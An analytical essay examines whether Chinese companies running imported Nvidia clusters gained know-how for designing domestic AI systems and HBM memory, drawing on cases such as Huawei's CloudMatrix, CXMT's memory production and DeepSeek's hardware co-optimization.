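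This rule is sensible for an operator but limits what the company learns about the chip. Its staff become good at deciding which server to pull out, whereas a chip designer would want to know why the part failed. The first clue is often a numbered error code from Nvidia's driver, and engineers learn from experience which codes call for a reset and which for a replacement. Much of that experience would be useless with a Huawei accelerator, which has its own driver and weaknesses.

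### Networks, electricity and heat

Knowledge of networks carries over more easily. A switch that has several equally good routes to a destination usually picks one by a hash, a calculation on the packet's address. In an ordinary cloud data center, this spreads millions of small flows roughly evenly across the routes. But training produces a few very large flows, of perhaps 400 gigabits a second each, according to @Scale's *Alibaba HPN*. Two of them may land on the same cable while another cable carries nothing.

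Chinese operators have dealt with network congestion in different ways. Alibaba's network, HPN, connects about 15,000 GPUs with two layers of switches instead of the usual three, which leaves fewer points where traffic can be routed badly. Each server also connects to two switches, so one broken link doesn't cut it off. *HPN* (Qian, Zhai and Cao, 2025) reports that training ran more than 14.9% faster. ByteDance kept three layers, grouped the servers that exchange the most data under the same switch, and wrote its own congestion control, which slows senders when a link fills up. DeepSeek, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, turned off the standard congestion control because its engineers found no settings that suited both training and storage traffic. They planned the traffic in advance to prevent congestion.

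Tencent's engineers kept the hash but wrote a controller that moves crowded flows to other routes. They also gave the top layer of the network as much capacity as the layers below, while Meta accepted a ratio of 1 to 2.8. In *Astral*, Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report that a cheaper top layer with less capacity cut one demanding kind of communication by up to 52% but slowed training by no more than 3%. Tencent paid for the full capacity anyway because newer models use that kind of communication more, and because it wanted to place customers' jobs anywhere in the network. These engineers have design know-how, since they know which alternatives they rejected and why, but it concerns the network around the chip.

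Electricity and heat also become design problems at this scale. When tens of thousands of GPUs pause together to save a checkpoint, their power consumption can rise or fall by tens of megawatts, which Meta described as straining the limits of the power grid. Meta also found that training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day, because GPUs slow down in the midday heat. Tencent replaced its conventional backup power with a direct-current system that lets a rack briefly draw up to 30% more than its rated power. It also moved the cool air intake from the sides of its racks to the bottom, which reduced the temperature difference between racks from 1°C to 0.11°C, and used liquid cooling only on the hottest components. Together these changes improved its data centers' energy efficiency by up to 16%.

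GPU hardware accounted for 2% of the problems Tencent counted, and the servers' settings and software environment for 32%. The contrast with Meta's 58.7% may mostly reflect how each company counts, since Tencent was classifying anomalies in its network infrastructure. Tencent's figures still suggest that much of what goes wrong in a cluster lies outside the accelerator, where an operator can inspect and change things.

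### Did running clusters lead to building them?

DeepSeek is a good case because its backer, High-Flyer, was neither a cloud company nor an equipment maker. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s that High-Flyer designed in 2021, drawing on experience with a smaller one. The engineers bought the PCIe version of the A100, which plugs into an ordinary server, and gave each server one network card where Nvidia's DGX-A100 had nine. They split the network into two halves with few links between them, and wrote a scheduler that allowed only one job at a time to use both halves. The design needed 122 switches, compared with an estimated 1,320 for a DGX cluster. Each GPU did about 83% as much work as in Nvidia's design, but the cluster cost half as much.

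These savings depended on knowing what the cluster would be used for. Most models in 2021 were small enough to train well without fast links between GPUs, but when large language models arrived, DeepSeek had to add those links. Errors in the added connectors made up 42.57% of the GPU errors that the company logged in a year. After running the cluster for several years, the engineers changed their minds about part of its design and planned one network card per GPU for the next one, close to Nvidia's arrangement.

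ByteDance achieved something similar mainly in software. On 12,288 GPUs, its system reached 55.2% of the theoretical maximum speed, while Nvidia's open-source Megatron-LM reached 41.2% on the same cluster. ByteDance in effect got a third more computing from the same chips, though part of the gain came from changes to the model. Tencent's engineers say they designed a network that could connect half a million GPUs partly because the GPUs supplied to China are weaker.

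However, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent also had experience building ordinary data centers. Alibaba had been running SONiC, an open-source operating system for switches that came from Microsoft, since 2017 and had it on more than 100,000 devices, according to the SONiC Foundation (2024). Its engineers would have known a lot about switches before the company bought its first large GPU cluster. The operators' papers also come from companies with something to advertise and secrets to keep. ByteDance's *ByteScale* (2025) describes training on more than 12,000 GPUs but omits their exact number and type as confidential.

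All these clusters used imported accelerators, so companies learned from them how to build a system around Nvidia's chips. The next question is whether anyone in China could build one around Chinese chips.

### CloudMatrix 384 and its rivals

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which went on sale in 2025, connects 384 Ascend accelerators so closely that software can treat them as one machine. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of 16 racks. Twelve contain the accelerators, eight to a server, and 192 of Huawei's own general-purpose processors, while the other four contain only switches. A network that Huawei calls the Unified Bus moves data between servers at least 97% as fast as it moves inside one.

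The natural comparison is with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. Computing power is given in petaflops, or million billions of calculations a second, for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Huawei and Nvidia published those figures, and the electricity figures are 2025 estimates by SemiAnalysis, a research firm.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
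| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| Peak computing power | About 300 petaflops | About 180 petaflops |
| Per accelerator | 0.8 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops |
| Electricity | About 560 kilowatts | About 145 kilowatts |
| Kilowatts per petaflop | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Huawei made up for a chip with a third of the computing power by using more than five times as many. Its system needs over twice as much electricity for the same peak computing power. This only works if the network is good enough to keep the extra chips from waiting, so CloudMatrix is mainly an achievement of system design. Zuo and colleagues reported that it served a DeepSeek model more efficiently, relative to the chips' theoretical speed, than Nvidia's H100 and H800 did in published results. Huawei ran that test itself, and the measure leaves out electricity use.

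Other Chinese companies announced large systems in the autumn of 2025. Alibaba showed a rack for 128 accelerators. Baidu, another longtime user of Nvidia's hardware, planned systems of 256 and 512 of its own Kunlun chips for 2026. Sugon, a server maker affiliated with the joint venture that licensed AMD's processor design, presented a rack with 640 accelerators. Huawei announced the Atlas 950, with 8,192 accelerators in 160 cabinets, for the end of 2026. By Huawei's comparison, it would have about 57 times as many processors as Nvidia's next rack and 6.7 times the computing power. The makers' figures for peak speed are little evidence of how well the systems run real jobs for months.

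Alibaba and Baidu are the best evidence that operators go on to build systems, since both ran Nvidia clusters for years before designing racks for other chips. But Huawei and Sugon are equipment makers, and Huawei was the first to sell a large system of this kind, so operating experience was not the only route to building one.

### Where Huawei's knowledge came from

Huawei probably did not learn to build CloudMatrix by running Nvidia's racks. The United States put the company on a trade blacklist in 2019, and American rules have never allowed the sale of Blackwell racks in China. According to Zuo and colleagues, systems like this take several years to design and deploy, so work on CloudMatrix probably started before anyone could buy an NVL72.

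Huawei uses other companies' published operating experience. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Huawei's next network, justifies its requirements with the length and scale of Meta's Llama 3 run and a published estimate of how often links fail in a 100,000-GPU cluster. From these it argues for a network that routes around broken links, and for one spare accelerator in every rack of 64. Zuo and colleagues similarly use DeepSeek's published account of running its models on H800s as a reference for their own software. These lessons came from operating Nvidia's machines, but Huawei didn't need access to the machines to learn them, and the most useful log came from an American company.

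Huawei may also have learned more directly, from engineers who know Nvidia's hardware. Ten of Zuo's co-authors on the CloudMatrix paper work at SiliconFlow, a Chinese start-up that runs AI models for customers. They presumably know Nvidia's hardware well and could tell Huawei where its own system was awkward to use, but the paper doesn't describe who contributed what.

Huawei's telecom background seems to have mattered more. The company began in telephone equipment and has designed switches and optical links for decades. The layered network in most AI clusters comes from telephone exchanges. Charles Clos of Bell Labs published the mathematics in 1953, showing how a large exchange could connect any caller to any other with fewer switches. CloudMatrix uses two layers of this kind with no loss of capacity between them. It also relies heavily on optical links, because its racks stand too far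 apart for copper cables at those speeds. Nvidia kept its fast connections inside one rack and used copper, which saves power. A company that already made optical equipment could more easily choose optical links. China Telecom and Huawei also tested a network for training models across distant data centers, in *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training*.

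Published standards account for much of the rest. CloudMatrix has two networks besides the Unified Bus. One uses RoCE, a standard for moving data directly between machines' memories over Ethernet, and the other is ordinary Ethernet. Huawei's engineers kept both for compatibility with existing software and data centers. They also support PyTorch, the most widely used programming framework for AI, and offer tools for converting code written for Nvidia's CUDA. Nvidia's public specifications also help competitors. InfiniteHBD, a research design published in the 2025 proceedings of the networking conference ACM SIGCOMM, would cost 31% as much as the NVL72 by its designers' estimate. They could use the NVL72 as a target without operating one.

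The origin of the Unified Bus is harder to trace. Liao and colleagues analyzed the training of one of Huawei's own models and found that about 97% of the traffic came from methods that keep data among nearby accelerators. They therefore proposed short copper cables for most connections, and estimated that this would need 93% fewer optical modules than a conventional network. The lesson probably came from Huawei's earlier Ascend clusters, from simulation or from the literature, rather than from running CloudMatrix with its many optical links, because the paper appeared in March 2025, before CloudMatrix had seen much commercial use.

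The main limit of this evidence is that most of what operators learned about networks, checkpoints, cooling and power would be much the same with Ascend chips, so a company could in principle have learned it on Chinese hardware. Few Chinese companies would have wanted to try in 2021, when DeepSeek built its cluster. Imported chips let companies start earlier and practice on hardware whose software worked. There is no record of a similar Chinese company that did without imported chips, so nobody can say how many years they saved.

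### The Tianhe supercomputers

China's National University of Defense Technology had moved from imported chips to a domestic accelerator some years earlier. Its Tianhe-1A supercomputer topped the world ranking in November 2010 with over 14,000 Intel processors and about 7,000 Nvidia GPUs. The university designed the interconnect, the network joining these chips, which had roughly twice the bandwidth of the InfiniBand equipment then on the market. Tianhe-2 took first place in June 2013 with 32,000 Intel processors, 48,000 of Intel's Xeon Phi accelerators and a newer domestic interconnect.

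The university planned to upgrade Tianhe-2 with more Intel chips, but in 2015 the US government refused Intel a license, citing the use of the Tianhe machines in work on nuclear explosives. The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, came into service around the end of 2017 with a Chinese accelerator, the Matrix-2000, in place of the Xeon Phi. Its measured speed on the standard test rose from 34 to 61 petaflops. (The test uses 64-bit arithmetic, so these petaflops are not comparable with those of AI systems.)

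The dates don't fit well with the idea that the country learned to build accelerators by running foreign ones. The university presented the plan for its accelerator at a conference in Germany in July 2015, only months after the refusal, so its engineers must have begun earlier. They had been designing their own processors for years, and both Tianhe machines already contained small numbers of these. The operators and the designers also belonged to the same institution, unlike those at Tencent and Huawei.

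Years of running Tianhe-2 gave its engineers a working system in which to install the Matrix-2000. They knew the interconnect, power supply and cooling because they had built them, and their users already had programs that ran on accelerators. They could replace one component and compare the result with Intel's. But they kept Intel's main processors, and the upgrade arrived more than two years late. Little public information exists about who manufactured the chip, but foreign factories were much easier to use then than they are for Chinese AI chips today.

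An and colleagues consider supercomputers like Tianhe-2A unsuitable for AI training because these machines lack the lower-precision arithmetic that training uses. They still credit them with valuable lessons in networking and in building at scale, but don't say which lessons DeepSeek used.

### What a renter would miss

A company that rents a cluster over the internet, the lowest level of access, can still learn much of this. It can overlap calculation with communication, save checkpoints in two stages and time each GPU's work to find slow machines, because these are all done in software. If it rents enough GPUs for one job, it will also see the failures that only appear at scale.

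A renter will mostly not find out what caused a cluster's problems. Meng and colleagues describe a training job at Tencent that had slowed down. Engineers timed the job and found that communication was the cause, then checked individual connections and found some running at less than half their proper speed. They traced those connections through the network, found long delays between two switches, and read the switches' internal counters, which showed that a poor choice of routes had overloaded one link. A renter could probably have timed the job and perhaps checked the connections, but the rest needs access to the provider's switches. Tencent's engineers had even obtained details of the hash that the switches use to choose routes from the company that made them.

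A renter also sees few of the statistics that a system designer would want. When a server breaks, the provider replaces it and the customer's job restarts. The provider keeps the broken part and the record of how it failed, along with failure records from every other customer's servers. The customer might notice a slight slowdown in the afternoon without knowing that the weather caused it. Very large customers can negotiate for whole buildings and detailed monitoring, which makes renting more like owning.

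Renting is the only lawful way for a Chinese company to use Nvidia's newest racks. Its programmers can learn how to spread a model over 72 closely connected GPUs, and they could apply much of that to a system of 384 Ascend chips. They would know what software for such a machine should do, but the engineers who cool it and keep its links working would have to learn their work in China.

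## What an operator can and cannot learn about memory integration

Operators learn mostly about the parts of a cluster they can reach, such as cables, switches, coolant and software. They can't reach the memory of an H200, which sits beside the processor in a sealed package that data centers don't open. Yet memory was the main shortage for Chinese accelerator makers in 2026. If running imported chips taught a country memory integration, which means making stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and joining them to the processor, access to those chips would be worth far more than their computing power alone.

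### From memory wafer to finished package

An HBM stack begins as wafers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. An ordinary DRAM chip has contacts only on its surface. For HBM, machines also etch thousands of narrow holes into the silicon and fill them with copper, so that each chip can connect to the ones above and below it. Technicians glue the wafer to a stiff carrier and grind its back until it is about 50 micrometers thick, thinner than most human hair. They cut the wafer into chips, and a bonding machine stacks eight or twelve of them, with tiny solder bumps joining the copper of each layer to the next.

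The base die sits under the memory stack, passes signals between the memory and the processor, and contains circuits for testing the stack. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Nvidia is developing its own base dies, which would take over some of the memory control its processors do now. That would make it harder to design the memory and the processor separately.

The packaging company then joins the stacks to the processor on an interposer, the thin layer of silicon wiring used in CoWoS. The wiring must be very fine because an H200 needs 6,144 data connections between its processor and its six stacks, not counting those for power and commands.

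Heat from the lowest memory layers is hard to remove because it has to travel up through all the others to reach the cooling plate on top of the package. Hot DRAM loses its charge faster and has to refresh more often, which leaves less time for useful work. Makers therefore fill the gaps between layers with a material that conducts heat and supports the bumps. SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, lets a liquid compound flow into the gaps after joining the layers, while Samsung puts a film between the layers and presses them together. The compound, temperature and pressure affect how well a stack cools and how many stacks survive the process.

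Factories test the dies before stacking them, because one bad die can ruin seven good ones. They then test the finished stack, and the packaging company tests the complete package. A fault costs more the later it appears, because a stack that fails after being joined to the processor usually ruins the processor and five good stacks as well.

Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* describes stacking as complex but less challenging than making the most advanced DRAM chips. A country that wants to make HBM therefore has to learn two difficult skills, making the DRAM and stacking it, and a third if it also wants to do the packaging.

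### Working out the speed of each pin

An outsider can work out a good deal about an H200's memory with simple arithmetic. Nvidia gives the total speed as 4.8 terabytes a second. The chip has six stacks, each with a 1,024-bit interface, which means 1,024 data pins that each carry one bit at a time. A byte is eight bits, so:

4.8 trillion bytes × 8 ÷ (6 × 1,024 pins) = 6.25 billion bits a second per pin

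The H200 uses HBM3E memory. Notebookcheck gives HBM3E's typical speed as 9.6 gigabits a second per pin, or about 1.2 terabytes a second per stack. Nvidia gets 0.8 terabytes a second from each stack, about two thirds of that. An operator can confirm this with a test program and conclude that Nvidia left some speed unused.

It is harder for an operator to find out why Nvidia runs the H200's memory below its rated speed. The H200 has the same processor die as the H100, whose memory circuits Nvidia designed for the older HBM3, so those circuits may set the limit. Nvidia may also have wanted to reduce heat or to use memory stacks that would have failed a faster test. An operator would see the chip behave the same way in each case.

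The same arithmetic works for other features. Khan and colleagues report that the H200's memory is 40% faster than the H100's. Going from five stacks to six adds 20%, so each stack must also be about 17% faster. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, but six standard eight-layer stacks of 24 gigabytes hold 144. Nvidia presumably keeps the other three gigabytes in reserve, perhaps to cover defects.

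None of this requires an H200, since the interface width is in a published industry standard and the rest is in Nvidia's datasheets.

### What the buyer never sees

An eight-layer stack is usable only if every layer bonds correctly. If each layer succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the share of good stacks is p⁸. Small differences in p have large effects on that share, and the effects grow as stacks get taller.

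| Chance that each layer bonds correctly | Good stacks, 8 layers | Good stacks, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% |
| 85% | 27% | 14% |

The model is crude, because real stacks have spare connections that can replace a few faulty ones, and dies also fail for reasons unrelated to bonding. But it explains why HBM makers care so much about small improvements. A factory that raises its yield per layer from 95% to 99% gets 40% more working stacks from the same number of dies.

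A buyer can't tell whether a memory stack came from a factory that discards 8 percent of its stacks or one that discards 34 percent, because the H200 arrives with six working stacks either way. A laboratory that cuts a stack open can measure its layers and bumps but, as with any chip, can't determine how many others the factory rejected.

Outsiders learn actual yields from people willing to disclose them. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited two anonymous sources who said that 20–30% of the HBM3E made by ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. If bonding eight layers caused all the losses, SK Hynix would be bonding about 96% of layers successfully and CXMT 82–86%. The losses surely have several causes, and only the manufacturers know how much each contributes.

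To raise the yield, engineers must find which step causes the losses. They compare failed stacks with the records of their source wafers, change a temperature or a pressure, and try again on the next batch. This is learning by doing, since most of the information comes from the failed stacks.

### What operators do learn about memory

Operators know better than almost anyone which jobs the memory slows down. Suppose a language model has 70 billion parameters and each takes up one byte. To write one token, which is a word or part of a word, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes. An H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second, so a single user gets at most about 69 tokens a second. The processor could do the arithmetic for roughly 14,000 tokens a second, so it spends nearly all its time waiting for memory.

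Operators serve many users at once because one reading of the model's parameters from memory is enough for all of them. But each user also needs some memory for a running record of the conversation, the key-value cache. A model that takes up 70 gigabytes leaves only about 10 for these records on an H100, which has 80, and about 71 on an H200. Khan and colleagues use a model of this size, Meta's Llama 2 70B, to explain how the H200 can double the H100's output with the same processor. Someone who has run such models for a year knows whether the next chip should have more memory, faster memory or neither.

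Operators also learn how memory fails. Salpekar and colleagues found that HBM was the largest single cause of interruptions in a job that Meta ran on about 32,000 GPUs after its smaller Llama 3 run. Nvidia's GPUs correct most small memory errors, count them, report the memory's temperature, and can replace a failing row of memory cells with a spare. With thousands of GPUs, an operator can compare errors with heat, age and workload, and decide when to remove a GPU before it stops a job.

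However, the operator's records don't show what went wrong inside the stack. A cracked copper connection, a weak solder bump and a leaky memory cell can all appear in the log as the same kind of error. The memory maker can tell them apart by cutting open the failed stack and looking up how it was made. Even if the operator knew that a bump had cracked from repeated heating, it still wouldn't know which filling compound would have prevented the crack.

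Operators can therefore write a good specification for memory. Huawei's newest accelerator, the Ascend 950, shows how valuable one can be. A language model first reads the user's prompt and then writes the answer. Reading takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory, so slow memory hinders it less. Huawei made one version for reading, the 950PR, with 1.6 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, and planned another for writing, the 950DT, with 4. Epoch AI thinks Huawei did this to save scarce HBM for the work that needs it most. Operators of Nvidia's chips certainly knew how the two stages differ, but anyone who read the research on it knew too.

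### Chinese HBM at the end of 2026

CXMT was founded in 2016, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm. It began mass-producing HBM2, an old generation, in 2024, about two years earlier than expected. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, reported that CXMT planned to start mass-producing HBM3 in 2026 and finish developing HBM3E in 2027. The HBM3 project ran late, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, though that site often passes on rumors. But The Information reported in *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* that CXMT was already making HBM3E in small quantities by August 2026. In late October, a Reuters source expected limited production within two months.

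CXMT's product is less similar to the Korean one than its name suggests. In tests it performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, and one source expected it to cost more than foreign equivalents. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3E in 2024, and by June 2026 both Korean companies were sending customers samples of HBM4E, two generations further on, according to The Investor, a Korean business publication. A factory that throws away three stacks in four would have few customers in an open market, but CXMT went ahead because Chinese chip designers couldn't get enough memory elsewhere.

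CXMT's HBM output is growing quickly from a low base. According to SemiAnalysis estimates used by Epoch AI, CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and would reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. A smaller company, XMC, also makes some. Epoch AI estimates that the two would supply enough HBM for about 240,000 accelerators in 2026, or nearly a million stacks at four per accelerator.

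Most of Huawei's accelerators that year had to use something else. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 comes to about 1.5 million chips with four sources of memory:

| Memory | Huawei chip | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably not HBM | Ascend 950PR | 1.6 | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, mostly from a stockpile | Ascend 910C | 3.2 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | Ascend 950DT | 4 | 240,000 |
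| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 4 | 80,000 |

The numbers are uncertain, and Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. The mix of suppliers is more certain, because a teardown of the Ascend 910C found processor dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese buyers had accumulated about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls on HBM took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expected the stockpile to run out in 2026. Since the controls began, Chinese chipmakers have increasingly bought through unofficial channels, where HBM could cost several times the normal price, according to Reuters' sources.

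Huawei has announced its own memory, HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0, but it is unclear what these are. In a picture said to show the 950PR, the memory modules sit too far from the processor to be HBM, so Epoch AI thinks HiBL is closer to the cheap memory in phones and laptops, probably from CXMT. HiZQ, which the 950DT uses, may also come from an outside factory. Tom's Hardware was surprised that CXMT had sent Huawei HBM3 samples, since Huawei was supposed to be using its own memory.

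The announced bandwidth of Huawei's 950DT is also in doubt. Its four stacks would need about 7.8 gigabits a second from each pin to move 4 terabytes a second in total, assuming each stack has the usual 1,024-bit interface. Standard HBM3 reaches 6.4, and CXMT's HBM3E performs more like HBM3. Either Huawei has memory with faster pins or a wider interface than CXMT's samples, or some 950DTs will be slower than announced.

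### Where the progress came from

Equipment is one obvious source. Epoch AI lists the tools needed for Huawei's plan to stack processors, which shares several steps with HBM. American controls cover the tools that fill the vertical holes with copper and some of those that etch them, but not those that cut wafers, hold them during thinning or inspect the result. Chinese companies, including the toolmaker Naura, are also developing machines to assemble HBM. But CXMT's yields suggest that equipment can't be the whole explanation, because a factory that rejects most of its output still lacks some of the know-how. The American task force of 1976 rated processing equipment without know-how as only moderately effective at transferring technology.

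CXMT got a good deal of its knowledge of memory integration from people it hired. 채 (2026), in *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*, retells testimony that the Korean newspaper JoongAng Ilbo reported from an appeal in Seoul. A former Samsung manager joined CXMT in 2015 after 28 years at Samsung. Other Samsung engineers followed, for at least twice their old salaries after tax and in some cases up to 3 billion won (about $2 million). According to the manager, CXMT's first recipe for an 18-nanometer DRAM process was poor. Then an engineer arrived who had worked on Samsung's process and, investigators found, had copied details of it by hand onto 12 notebook pages. The 615-step recipe was soon complete, and the order of its steps hardly changed afterward.

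In 2018 CXMT bought all the equipment for a production line at once, for 1.5 trillion won (over $1 billion). The manager testified that no one would do this without a recipe that was sure to work, and that he was "100%" certain the recipe was Samsung's. CXMT began mass-producing 18-nanometer DRAM in 2023, seven years after Samsung developed its own at a cost of 1.6 trillion won.

The testimony needs some caution. The manager denied the charges throughout his first trial, which ended in April 2026 with a seven-year sentence, and confessed only on appeal. In October the appeal court reduced his sentence to five years (이, 2026, *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*, ZDNet Korea). He worked on equipment spending, so he was inferring the recipe's origin from the size of the investment. Most of the other defendants say they didn't know of any stolen recipe, and that former Samsung engineers developed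 the process from their combined experience and memory. Either way, the knowledge came from people who had made DRAM at Samsung. The engineer and his notes also arrived together, as in Collins's laser laboratories, so nobody can say how useful the notes would have been without him.

The case concerns ordinary DRAM, which CXMT needs for the layers of a stack, not the stacking itself. Korean courts have also convicted a former SK Hynix employee who passed secrets to Chinese companies while looking for a new job, including at Huawei's chip unit. *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (Wang, 2026) reports that those secrets were about image sensors. Engineers with HBM experience may well have moved to CXMT too, since SK Hynix and Samsung have many of them and CXMT pays well, but these two prosecutions are not evidence that they did.

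CXMT's own research must account for much of the rest. Reuters' sources said it had been developing HBM3E internally since as early as 2024, by which time it was already producing HBM2. It has sent customers a second version of HBM3E with changes meant to improve the yield. One would expect low yields and a redesign from a company working out the stacking process for itself, though a company with a stolen recipe and less suitable tools might have the same trouble.

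The foreign memory stacks that Huawei bought probably helped with packaging. Joining them to Ascend processors in hundreds of thousands of chips teaches engineers to place stacks accurately and keep the package from warping. China also already had a large packaging industry, and JCET, one of its biggest companies, showed a packaging design for HBM3E in 2026. Finished accelerators give no such practice, because TSMC has already joined the memory to the processor. American rules nonetheless favor finished accelerators. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States bans the sale of HBM3E to China as a separate product but has agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s that contain it.

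No source attributes any of this progress to operating imported accelerators. Reuters, Epoch AI and the reports of the Korean trials all give other explanations for Chinese HBM. This is weak evidence by itself, since none of them examined whether operating the chips helped, but it is also hard to see how it would. CXMT's difficulties are in etching, filling, thinning and bonding, and data center logs contain no information about those steps.

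Operators could most plausibly contribute indirectly, through testing. Before a chip designer adopts a new memory, it has to decide which samples are good enough, but factory tests last hours or weeks while accelerators run for years. Engineers who have monitored thousands of H100s as they aged know roughly what error rates to tolerate, how errors increase with temperature, and which workloads trigger them. If they shared this with Huawei or Cambricon, those companies could reject weak stacks earlier and send CXMT more useful feedback. CXMT's engineers would still have to find out what had gone wrong in the factory.

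## Co-optimization, and operators that design their own chips

An operator who knows where a chip is slow can change the models and software that run on it, or ask a chip designer for a better chip. Co-optimization means doing both, so that models, software and hardware suit one another. DeepSeek, which worked with a chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, has published an unusually detailed account of its co-optimization.

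### How the H800 shaped DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the H800 has the same architecture as the H100, but its NVLink connection to other GPUs in the server runs at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. DeepSeek compensated by giving each server eight fast network cards.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to only a few of many small networks, called experts. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, which saves a great deal of arithmetic. However, the experts are on different GPUs, so tokens have to be sent between them. In the paper's example, 256 experts are spread over eight servers, 32 on each, and the router picks eight experts for every token.

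Data moves about four times as fast within an H800 server as between servers. DeepSeek's engineers therefore send a token to each server only once and pass on the copies over NVLink. They also restricted the model itself by changing the router so that it never picks experts on more than four servers. If it picked experts at random, a token would visit 5.3 of the eight servers on average, so the rule saves about a quarter of the traffic between servers.

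They also trained V3 with 8-bit numbers (FP8) for much of the arithmetic, where most developers used 16 bits. This halves the memory those numbers need. Tests on smaller models showed a loss of accuracy below 0.25%. But the H800 keeps only 13 binary digits after the point when adding 8-bit products, so small contributions can be lost from a long sum. The engineers divided the tables of numbers into small blocks, each with its own scaling factor. The GPU's main arithmetic units couldn't apply those factors, so it had to keep moving partial results to other units, which slowed the calculation.

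As with the speed of the H200's memory, knowing the limit of 13 digits doesn't explain why Nvidia chose it.

DeepSeek also compressed the key-value cache, the running record of each conversation. V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A conversation of 100,000 tokens would take up 7 gigabytes instead of 52 on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

DeepSeek's engineers gave each of a server's eight GPUs its own set of switches. Two layers of switches could then connect up to 16,384 GPUs, at an estimated network cost of $4,390 per GPU, compared with $7,500 for a conventional three-layer network. Training ran equally fast on both designs in a test with 2,048 GPUs. Export restrictions kept the company from buying enough GPUs to fill the network.

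The export controls don't explain all of this. The H800 has the same memory and 8-bit arithmetic as the H100, so engineers anywhere could have had the same reasons to compress the cache or use FP8. The controls better explain the routing rule, because the H800 has slower NVLink, and the company's small number of GPUs gave it a reason to economize on everything.

### What DeepSeek asked chip makers for

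Zhao and colleagues turned their difficulties into requests to the hardware industry. The table lists the main ones.

| Difficulty with the H800 | Request |
|---|---|
| Long 8-bit sums lose digits | More exact adders, or adjustable ones |
| Scaling factors force data to move between units | Arithmetic units that apply the factors themselves |
| Up to 20 of the GPU's processor blocks spend their time handling messages | A separate processor for communication, and one adapter for traffic within and between servers |
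| Some calculation errors go unnoticed | Better error detection, and diagnostic tools for customers |
| Models outgrow memory speed | Memory stacked directly on the processor |

The engineers' requests are most specific where they had measured something. They know how many digits the adder keeps and that a server needs roughly a terabyte a second of ordinary memory bandwidth to keep its connections busy. They cite other people's research on stacked memory and don't discuss how to build it at an acceptable yield.

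They also invented an 8-bit logarithmic number format that preserved more accuracy than FP8 when GPUs exchanged results. Converting to and from it on Nvidia's hardware could add 50–100% overhead to communication, so they dropped it and suggested that future chips do the conversion in dedicated circuits.

These requests were public, so Nvidia could read them too. Its Blackwell chips already supported a version of the scaling-factor request, and its newest network card could connect to four separate networks at once. The paper praised Huawei's Unified Bus for combining traffic within and between servers. Chinese chipmakers could thus learn from DeepSeek's experience, but it gave them no advantage over Nvidia, which presumably hears similar complaints from other customers.

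### From Nvidia's chips to Huawei's

DeepSeek worked more directly with Chinese hardware after that. In August 2025 it said that a number format in its V3.1 model was meant for upcoming Chinese chips. A month later Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 would support 8-bit and 4-bit formats. This looks like cooperation, but the formats were becoming an industry standard, so Huawei had good reason to adopt them anyway.

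On April 24, 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of V4. According to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, chips from Huawei and Cambricon could run it on the day of release, which in the past only Nvidia's could do. eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), an article on a Chinese local government website, reports that DeepSeek had checked its method of spreading experts among chips on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), also describes dropping the limit on how many servers a token can visit, a rule that was fitted to the H800 and lasted about one generation.

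The engineers now seem to prefer designs that suit many chips. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses an open standard for part of the model's 4-bit arithmetic so that as many kinds of hardware as possible can run it, though other formats were more accurate in tests. But no format suits every chip. Unpacking V4's 4-bit numbers was one of the main overheads of running the model on an older AMD GPU, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026).

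Huawei's chips gave outside users more trouble than the first-day announcements suggest. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two versions of V4-Flash on a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips. Yu had to make twelve changes to Huawei's version of the serving software and switch off several features that would have made it faster. The chips occasionally crashed with error codes that Yu couldn't trace, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it if necessary. Another fault corrupted the answers without an error message. One service handled four streams of requests well, but total output collapsed at six.

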